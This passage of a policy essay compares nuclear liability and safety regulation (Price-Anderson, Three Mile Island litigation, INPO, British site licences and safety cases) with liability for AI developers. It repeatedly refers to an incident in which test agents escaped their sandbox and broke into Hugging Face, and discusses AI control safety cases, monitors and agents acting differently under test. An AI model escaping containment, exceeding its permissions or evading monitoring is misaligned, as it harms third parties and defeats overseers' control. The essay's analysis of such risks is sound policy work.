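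This result supports limiting some claims by people who use AI agents. Sebastian Heyneman might have watched his agent more closely if he had known he could not recover the conference fee from its developer. But Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's test, and denying Hugging Face compensation would have given OpenAI less reason to be careful. The 1994 act makes a similar distinction by preserving the claims of people on the ground, who cannot choose whether a plane flies over them. The safe harbour in Illinois Senate Bill 3444 had no such exception for third parties.

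Aircraft owners also had a lot of information about the risk. By the time a plane is 18 years old, other pilots have usually flown the same model for many years, and federal investigators have published reports on its accidents. An AI company may replace a model within months, before its customers have learned how it fails.

The study cannot show how immunity affects manufacturers, because they had finished designing the old planes long before Congress changed the law. Helland and Tabarrok regard this as an advantage, since it let them isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. But for AI, the behaviour of developers matters most, because they can still change how they train, test and monitor their agents.

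## Three Mile Island and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. The companies thought a major accident extremely unlikely, but said they would have to leave the industry unless Congress limited their liability for one. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has amended several times and recently extended to 2065. Under the Act, compensation depends much less on whether the operator took reasonable care than in an ordinary negligence case.

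### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, money for victims would now come from three places:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owner must buy this cover for each site, and a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers provides it. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year.
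2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums, because the owners pay them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, they could raise about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may still not be enough, the owners must pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

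These sums total a little over $16 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider further relief if the money runs out, but has not promised any particular amount. The table applies the rules to three hypothetical accidents.

| Damage outside the plant | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
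| $300m | $300m | $0 | $0 |
| $5bn | $500m | $47m | $0 |
| $100bn | $500m | $166m | $84bn |

Companies split the excess equally per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The company whose reactor failed therefore pays no more per reactor than companies that had no part in the accident.

The Act also protects suppliers through a form of liability channelling. The operator's insurance covers anyone who is legally liable for the accident, including the companies that designed the reactor or made its parts. American claimants can still sue a supplier, but the money comes from the same pool. Many other countries, including Japan, let victims sue only the operator, although Japanese law sets no limit on what the operator owes. Either system would have helped DuPont with the lawsuits over jaw implants.

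### "Extraordinary nuclear occurrences"

In 1966 Congress made it easier to recover compensation after the worst accidents. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can no longer argue that it was careful or that the victim was partly to blame, because NRC regulations require operators' insurance policies and indemnity agreements to waive these defences. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their injury or loss, as they would under strict liability.

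Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* summarises the two tests an accident must meet to count as extraordinary. The accident must release a substantial amount of radiation outside the site, and it must have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage there.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency water supply, so part of the reactor's core melted. The accident remains the most serious at an American commercial reactor. But more than a year later, the NRC ruled in its *Determination* (1980) that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because it met only one of the two tests. Public Citizen had petitioned the NRC in July 1979, and was still objecting to the decision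 21 years later.

A law review article, *Abolishing the "Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence" Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, uses Three Mile Island to argue that Congress should drop the threshold. The accident suggests that the threshold is too high to help most victims. A person injured by a small release of radiation needs compensation as much as one of thousands injured by a large release.

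### The Three Mile Island claims

Insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and families returned several thousand dollars in unspent money. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' financial losses. According to the NRC, the insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. This was well within the $560 million then available, which the NRC says consisted of $475 million in private money and a government guarantee for the rest.

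People who blamed the accident for their illnesses were much less successful. More than 2,000 sued, and their cases moved between state and federal courts for years. In 1988 Congress created a federal claim for nuclear accidents, called a public liability action, and applied it to cases already under way. These claims follow state law except where it conflicts with federal law.

*In re TMI* (1995) then required the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, to decide what duty the plant's operators had owed. The claimants relied partly on an NRC rule that operators must keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", which resembles the British ALARP duty. The court refused to make that rule part of the standard of care. It agreed with the trial judge that having jurors apply the rule would essentially create a negligence standard. Jurors would then set safety standards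 "case by case and plant by plant", although Congress had given that job to the NRC, and even an operator that had worked diligently and in good faith might lose.

The court used numerical limits from the federal regulations instead. One set limited the concentrations of more than 100 radioactive substances at the edge of the site. An operator breaches its duty if it exceeds a limit, and only then. This is stricter than negligence for a careful operator that exceeds a limit, and more lenient for a careless one that stays within them. Another federal appeals court had similarly held, in a plant worker's case, that federal regulations were the "sole measure" of the duty (NRC, 1994).

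The owners of Three Mile Island admitted that radiation at the site boundary had exceeded a limit, which established duty and breach without proof that anyone had been careless. The claimants still had to prove causation. Lawyers on both sides agreed to try the claims of ten people first. The claimants' experts used evidence such as weather patterns, soil samples and damage to trees to estimate how much radiation had escaped. The trial judge excluded most of this testimony as scientifically unreliable, so the ten could not show that they had received a dose large enough to cause their tumours.

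The Third Circuit upheld the judgment against all ten test plaintiffs in *In re TMI Litigation* (1999). It revived the claims of about 2,000 others because the trial judge should not have dismissed their cases based on the ten test cases. But those claimants faced the same difficulty in proving their radiation doses, and the litigation ended in 2003.

The Third Circuit's *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc.* (2017) shows why such claims are hard to win. About 30% of people in industrialised countries develop cancer anyway, doctors cannot tell from a tumour whether radiation caused it, and it may appear many years after the exposure. More than 70 people in that case blamed their cancers on a uranium fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. They had documents that would help in most negligence cases, including a 1974 internal memo describing uranium losses through "gross irresponsibility".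 They lost because they could not show that radiation had exceeded the limit at the edge of the restricted area, or that each of them had been exposed to enough of it.

Victims of AI agents may find causation easier to prove than radiation victims do. Radiation leaves no record of where it came from, but OpenAI's logs and the agents' written reasoning showed in detail how the agents broke into Hugging Face. Breach would be harder to settle the way the Third Circuit did. Scientists can measure radiation at a plant's fence and have decades of evidence about its effects, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger an agent poses. A legislature that wanted fixed limits would have to use a cruder test, such as whether an agent had left its sandbox.

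### Karen Silkwood and punitive damages

Federal control of nuclear safety does not always protect a company from punishment under state law. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. Over three days in November 1974, monitors repeatedly detected plutonium on her, and company staff then found it in her apartment. She died in a car crash less than a week later, and her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination.

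Kerr-McGee suggested that Karen Silkwood had taken the plutonium herself to embarrass the company. The jurors rejected this and found that the company had negligently let the plutonium escape. They awarded $505,000 in compensation, nearly all of it for personal injury, and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee replied that it had complied with most federal rules. The official investigation had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

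In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law did not prevent the $10 million punitive award. Congress had reserved safety regulation for the federal government, but it had also assumed that injured people could still use state tort law. The court accepted that this created some tension, because an Oklahoma jury could punish Kerr-McGee for bad safety procedures that the state could not order it to change. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 1986 Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

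In 1988, Congress limited the decision by barring courts from awarding punitive damages against a company if the government has agreed to cover its liability for the accident. A companion ruling of the same name, the Third Circuit's *In re TMI* (1995), held that this amendment did not stop the Three Mile Island claimants from seeking punitive damages. They alleged that the owners had known about faulty equipment and falsified leak test results. But a jury can consider punitive damages only if the claimant has a valid underlying claim, and few of the claimants could prove that the accident had made them ill.

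### Whether the cap subsidises risk

Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. In the $100 billion example, the industry pays about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. An operator that considered only its own liability would spend too little on preventing such an accident. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has far exceeded $16 billion, so damages above the cap are a real possibility.

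Few operators could pay $100 billion in damages, so without the Act's cap on liability, they would usually go bankrupt. Victims might then receive only the value of one company and its insurance. The Act's retrospective premiums probably give them more money than unlimited liability would. The cap is therefore worth less to operators than the full amount of uncovered damage, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure well.

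The Act's defenders also argue that shared payments make operators watch one another, because each would pay for an accident at another operator's plant. The incentive is real but probably weak. If there were a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident large enough to use up the whole fund, the expected cost would be about $166,000 a year for each reactor. By comparison, an industry executive told the journalist Francisco Camacho that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

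The timing also suggests that the other losses an accident could cause mattered more to operators than the retrospective premiums. Congress introduced the premiums in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, but operators did not set up a serious system for checking one another until after Three Mile Island. The accident had shown them that they could lose much more than a premium. The plant's owners lost a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion, far more than the insurers paid to the public. Other companies faced new safety rules and a more hostile public.

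An AI developer would not lose its main asset in the same way. OpenAI still had its models after the July breach, and it could use them again once it had improved its safeguards.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to prevent another accident like Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. INPO collects operating data, visits plants and tells its members about mistakes and good practice elsewhere. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive" than the NRC's. The NRC relies on INPO for some oversight of training.

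INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can pressure managers. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

No American plant has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO began work, and research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Neither organisation prevented the severe corrosion that workers found at the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO, thought its influence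 depended on the NRC's power to punish companies that ignored INPO.

Newer companies are less willing to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's supplier scheme. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. INPO can reasonably reply that a serious accident at a small reactor would also damage the whole industry.

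### Copying the Act for AI

Cristian Trout wants Congress to adapt much of this system for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes making developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as he argues they did in the nuclear industry. Weil has also proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance, but with punitive damages instead of a cap.

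Some disasters would be too large for private insurers. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government cover such risks and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous its work is. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

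Trout's system would avoid some of the problems with negligence. A victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, and a developer could not escape the cost of a likely disaster by having too little money to pay for it. But someone would have to decide what counted as a critical AI occurrence, and the NRC took over a year to decide that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Trout's definition is broader because it includes near misses. OpenAI's agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face without causing a wider disaster, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the agents "easily could have" caused one.

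Exclusive liability also suits nuclear operators better than developers of general-purpose agents. A nuclear operator controls how its reactor runs, while thousands of businesses may give the same agent different tasks and permissions. If a hospital could never be liable for a disaster involving its agent, it would have less reason to supervise it. The argument for making the developer exclusively liable is stronger where the developer runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did in July.

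The government's fees would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. Rewarding experts for honesty does not help if they are all wrong, or if their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Nuclear insurers also had little accident data in 1957, but they could inspect a plant that would change slowly over the decades.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) proposes that a federal body certify developers that document their safety work properly. It suggests that a liability cap could persuade companies to take part, and cites the Price-Anderson Act as an example. This misreads the Act somewhat, because nuclear companies must meet federal safety standards and cannot run a reactor without a licence. The paper acknowledges that a cap does not change the actual danger. Its proposal would still be better for victims than Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which offered developers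 immunity without setting up any fund.

Retrospective premiums would work differently in an industry with so few companies. Six AI developers would each have to be liable for $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. The richest could afford that, and it is less than the owner of 20 reactors would owe. Since each developer would bear a sixth of the cost of a rival's disaster, it would have a much stronger reason to watch the others than most nuclear operators do. But a new company might not be able to guarantee $2.5 billion, and established developers could use the scheme to keep competitors out.

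In an October 2026 opinion piece for Live Science, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj urged AI companies to learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. He calls the largest companies "hostages of one another". He still considers government regulation essential, but wants the companies to act before an accident makes them lose their credibility and face legal consequences.

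Bhardwaj is right that one company's accident can hurt the others, as when nonprofits sued five AI developers after the July breach. But AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in 1979. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so one could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers. An AI developer that explained its testing methods might help a rival release a better model. Agreements between competitors about when to release products could also break antitrust law. And a developer might gain customers from a rival's accident.

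Bhardwaj also describes companies feeling compelled to follow a reckless competitor. Nuclear operators had less of this problem, because one plant's shortcuts did not force others to follow. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to spread good practice and also reassure careful companies that their rivals were being careful too. That would probably require inspectors inside the laboratories and a regulator that could penalise a company for refusing to let them in.

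## Britain's nuclear safety cases and their nearest equivalents in AI

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant in Britain must first argue in writing that the plant will be safe, and a regulator can refuse to let it start. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wrote that releases of the most powerful models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Some American states now require safety documents from AI developers but do not make them wait for permission.

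### The site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent public body, decides whether to grant one and charges the applicant for the work.

ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains what an applicant must show. The applicant must be a company or similar body that will control the site itself, even if it belongs to a larger group. The site must be suitable, and the operator of a power reactor may need rights over the land for several hundred years. The applicant also needs competent staff, including engineers who understand the design well enough to judge contractors' work. Because British operators are strictly liable for nuclear injury and damage, it must have insurance or other funds to compensate victims.

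ONR tells an applicant about any shortcomings and gives it a chance to correct them. If ONR still refuses the application, the applicant has no statutory right of appeal. It can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, ask a court to decide whether the decision was lawful, or improve the application and resubmit it.

A licensed operator still needs ONR's permission to switch on a reactor. ONR sets "hold points", where work must stop until ONR allows it to continue. These typically come before the operator pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, before it brings in fuel, and before the reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction. At each one, the operator normally submits a safety case for the next stage.

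### Conditions and independent review

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a licence, and ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them. Most set a goal and let the operator decide how to reach it. Several would make sense in an AI laboratory:

- Condition 14 requires safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning, and Condition 15 requires the operator to review them periodically.
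- Condition 22 covers changes to a plant and experiments on it. ONR can make the operator obtain consent before each stage.
- Condition 23 requires the operator to work out safe limits for each operation, called operating rules, and to stay within them at all times.
- Condition 31 lets ONR order the operator to shut down any process. The operator then needs ONR's consent to restart it.
- Condition 34 requires the operator to prevent leaks of radioactive material, so far as is reasonably practicable, and to ensure that none can happen without someone detecting it.

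Condition 13 also requires the operator to appoint a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members. At least one must be independent of the operator's operations, and an independent member must attend every meeting. ONR receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days and can have a member removed. The committee only gives advice, and most of its members may work for the operator, but an operator that rejects the advice must tell ONR why.

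### A small safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence that supports the argument. A real one may run to many volumes, but an invented example, a pond for used nuclear fuel, shows the structure. The fuel still gives off heat, so pumps circulate cooling water, and the fuel must stay submerged.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the cooling fails, the fuel will stay under water until staff restore it. |
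| Argument | The water would take about 16 days to fall to the top of the fuel. Staff can add water within one day, using either of two pumps. |
| Evidence | Heat calculations that a second team has checked, monthly pump tests and a timed drill. |

The 16 days come from a simple heat calculation. The pond holds 2,000 tonnes of water at 40°C, half of it above the fuel, and the fuel gives off 2 megawatts of heat. At that rate the water would take about three days to start boiling, and the upper 1,000 tonnes would take another 13 days to boil away.

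The calculation also produces an operating rule that the fuel in the pond must never give off more than 2 megawatts. Adding enough fuel to double the heat would cut the 16 days to eight, and the operator would need a new safety case before doing so.

A good reviewer would ask how the argument could fail even if all the evidence were true. For example, both pumps might use the same electricity supply as the cooling system, so a power cut would stop all three even though each pump had passed every monthly test.

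### Gross disproportion

British law usually requires an operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers commonly express as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Courts have long interpreted these words using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

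Under the Hand formula, a precaution is necessary if its burden B is less than P × L, the expected harm. *Edwards* asks for more. The operator must take the precaution unless

B > k × P × L,

where k is well above 1. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed its value.

In the earlier example, isolating a test computer cost $50,000 and the expected harm was $20,000. Under Hand's formula, a company could reasonably leave the computer connected. Under *Edwards*, it would probably have to isolate the computer, because a cost two and a half times the expected harm is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the chance of the $20 million loss were one in a million, the expected harm would be only $20, and the company could leave the computer connected even under *Edwards*.

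The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance on keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) covers any reasonably foreseeable risk, even if it has never caused harm. Whether the operator can afford a precaution is irrelevant under the guidance, so a company cannot use its lack of assets to justify taking less care.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about knitting workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) discusses this remark. If Lord Mance was right, the British test is much closer to Hand's. However, ONR still uses gross disproportion as its usual test, so an operator that wants ONR's consent has to take it into account.

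### A crime without an accident

Workplace safety is one of the few areas in which ordinary carelessness can be enough for a serious criminal conviction in Britain. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect their workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 33 makes it an offence to fail in that duty, whether or not anyone is injured.

*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a worker who died while driving a small dumper truck. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that prosecutors need only prove that the way people were working created a risk of injury, and do not have to identify what the employer should have done differently. The risk must be a material one that a reasonable person would guard against, according to *R v Chargot*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS.

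Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In negligence, the burden is on the claimant to prove that the defendant should have done more. The difference matters most when nobody knows how likely an accident was. A claimant who cannot estimate that likelihood may lose a negligence case, whereas in a British prosecution the uncertainty counts against the employer.

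An employer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but it is up to the employer, as defendant, to raise the point. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal departed from earlier decisions that had treated foreseeability as irrelevant to what is "reasonably practicable".

Individuals can be guilty too. Under section 7, employees, including engineers, commit an offence if they fail to take reasonable care for the safety of other people. Under section 37, prosecutors can charge a director or senior manager if the company's offence happened with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, explains that consent and connivance both involve knowledge and a decision (*Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar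 officer*). Neglect is broader, and HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns directors that they cannot avoid the charge by arranging the business so that they stay ignorant. A guilty manager may face a fine, disqualification as a director or up to two years in prison.

The Act applies to AI developers in Britain as it does to other employers. In principle, HSE could prosecute a London company that let hacking agents reach a hospital's network, even if the agents did no harm there. HSE would struggle to use the Act for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which put data and money at risk more than anyone's health.

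### The prosecution of Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world. In 2024 ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the site, for poor computer security. ONR brought the case under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 rather than the 1974 Act, but here too it did not have to show that anyone had been harmed.

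Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to follow its own approved security plan, according to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network. It had also not arranged for an authorised tester to carry out annual checks of its ordinary computers or its operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. NucNet reports that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack.

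ONR had no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses. But one of its inspectors had noted that the site might need up to 18 months to recover from a successful ransomware attack. Sellafield Ltd had known about the problems for a long time and had not responded effectively to ONR's interventions.

The judge placed the company's culpability at the high end of "medium". After allowing for its guilty plea and public funding, he fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253 towards the prosecution's costs. That is a small sum for such a large site, and paying it largely moved public money from one part of the state to another. The conviction and the publicity may have mattered more to the managers. ONR reported that new leaders were already giving security closer attention.

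Fines were similar when people were hurt. Sellafield Ltd paid £320,000 under the 1974 Act after an electrical accident left a worker with burns to 15–20% of his body (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident* (2020)). It paid £400,000 after a fitter fell from a ladder and seriously injured his back (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall* (2023)).

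Nobody could have sued Sellafield Ltd in negligence over its computers, because nobody had suffered any damage. OpenAI was in a similar position at the start of July 2026, when its agents had taken over its package service but no outsider had yet lost anything. If OpenAI had been working under an approved security plan and broken it, a regulator with ONR's powers could have acted before the agents reached Hugging Face.

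### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the plane for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded that the fire most likely started when leaking fuel touched a very hot air duct, and that the safety case should have exposed this danger.

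His Nimrod Review (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. People had set out to document that belief instead of testing it. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft.

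AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and thinks the company rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, a rule requiring safety cases might only produce neater accounts of decisions that managers had already made.

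Britain's nuclear industry has a related complaint about ALARP. In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton how to build nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said many of those it consulted wanted ALARP reviewed. According to the report, the way operators and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and a "reluctance to challenge and debate", which adds cost and delay. The final report, Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), attributed part of the industry's high costs to regulation and made 47 recommendations, including a more proportionate approach to risk.

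The UK government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, so the law may soon demand less of operators. The taskforce's instructions gave it a reason to look for excessive caution, and some of the complaints it heard came from companies that pay for the precautions. But reluctance to challenge harms safety as well as budgets. Haddon-Cave found something similar in the Nimrod's safety case, which people approved without challenging it.

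### Safety cases for AI agents

Researchers have been adapting safety cases to AI since at least 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments a developer could make, including that its model is too weak to cause a disaster, that controls around the model would prevent one, and that the model would behave well even without controls. OpenAI could not have used the first argument in July, because its test was meant to measure how well the models could hack.

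*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, is closer to what OpenAI needed. Its claim is that an agent used inside a company will not smuggle out sensitive data. For evidence, one team builds versions of the agent that try as hard as they can to steal data, and another team tests whether the company's monitors and restrictions stop them. The argument holds only if the first team brought out the agent's full ability, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company estimated the remaining risk cautiously.

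A safety case for restarting the hacking tests on 7 July might have claimed that the agents could not reach anyone else's computers. OpenAI could have pointed to its repairs after the June takeover, but a reviewer would have asked why agents that had found one way out would not find another, and OpenAI had little evidence that they would not. A duty like the one in Condition 34 would have been even harder to meet, because nobody was monitoring those tests for an escape. If a regulator had ordered the shutdown in early July, OpenAI would also have needed consent to restart.

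OpenAI might have written a plausible safety case, and the regulator might have accepted it. The flaw that the agents exploited was new to the company, and a regulator might not have known about it either. But someone outside the testing team would have had to read about the message board, which OpenAI says its own leaders did not understand.

The evidence is also weaker than in nuclear engineering, because nobody can calculate what a new agent will try in the way that physicists can calculate how fast a spent fuel pond will boil. A test shows only what the agent did under the test conditions, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Licensing at ONR's pace could also be too slow for AI. ONR may need more than a year to relicense an existing site for a new kind of installation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model it wanted to test. A workable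 system for AI would probably have to approve methods of containing and monitoring agents, then check that each new model stayed within the conditions under which those methods had worked.

### Risk reports and state laws

Some developers already publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025 Anthropic issued a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that later led to catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave its reasons. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument. But Anthropic had already been selling the model for five months when it published the report. The company also chose the reviewer and set its own threshold for acceptable risk, and nobody outside it had the power to stop the release.

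California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this practice into law. Developers of the most powerful models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about these risks.

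New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been the nearest American equivalent to the British duty, but later amendments removed it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

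| | Whose permission the company needs | What it must show | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site | ONR's, for the licence and at hold points | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | ONR's assessment and a safety committee |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody's | It has published a framework and follows it | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody's | Much the same as in California | None before release |
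| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody's | Much the same as in California | Annual audit from 2028 |

A developer could therefore comply with these laws while running a considerable risk, if it described its approach honestly and kept to it. The laws could still cover a failure like Sellafield's, where the company did not follow its own plan. Auditors would help catch such failures, but they would do less about a weak framework unless they could also judge whether its precautions were adequate.

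Incident reporting has gaps as well. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But in California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July breach did not. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the model does so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents did that. A British nuclear operator has to record, investigate and report a leak of radioactive material even if nobody goes near it.

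Congress may extend the state approach to the whole country. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, as essentially a federal version of the Californian and New York laws. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But mandatory rules do not necessarily give a regulator the power to refuse permission, which gives a British safety case much of its force.

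### Safety documents in a negligence case

Liability can discourage developers from writing down what they know, but Kierans and colleagues think careful developers would benefit from keeping more records. They cite research on nuclear security by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability exposure and make the company easier to insure and finance.

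A safety case could have helped or hurt OpenAI, depending on its contents and what the company then did. If OpenAI had identified the package service as a likely escape route and explained in the safety case how it had isolated and monitored the agents, the document would have been good evidence of reasonable care. If OpenAI had identified the same danger but run the tests without monitors anyway, Hugging Face could have used the document to prove foreseeability and perhaps to seek punitive damages. A vague safety case would have been little use to either side, although an expert witness could have told the jury what a competent author would have included.

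The state laws create a further risk for developers that break their promises. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant could try to invoke this rule against a developer that had ignored its own published framework. The developer would answer that SB 53 is about catastrophes, so the claimant's argument would be much stronger after a disaster than after a breach like the one in July.

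British nuclear operators have less to fear from their own documents, because they are strictly liable for nuclear accidents and victims do not have to prove carelessness. Without good records, an operator prosecuted under the 1974 Act will struggle to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. In America, the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would give AI developers a similar incentive to keep records, because they would have to prove that they had been careful, and a company that had avoided writing anything down would have little evidence to show the jury.

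## Davis-Besse: American nuclear engineers prosecuted for false statements

American nuclear engineers can go to prison for lying to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but rarely for carelessness. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. A few months earlier, staff had assured the NRC that they had inspected the lid properly. The hole injured nobody, so no outsider had a negligence claim, but federal juries convicted two engineers of deceiving the NRC.

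### The corroded lid

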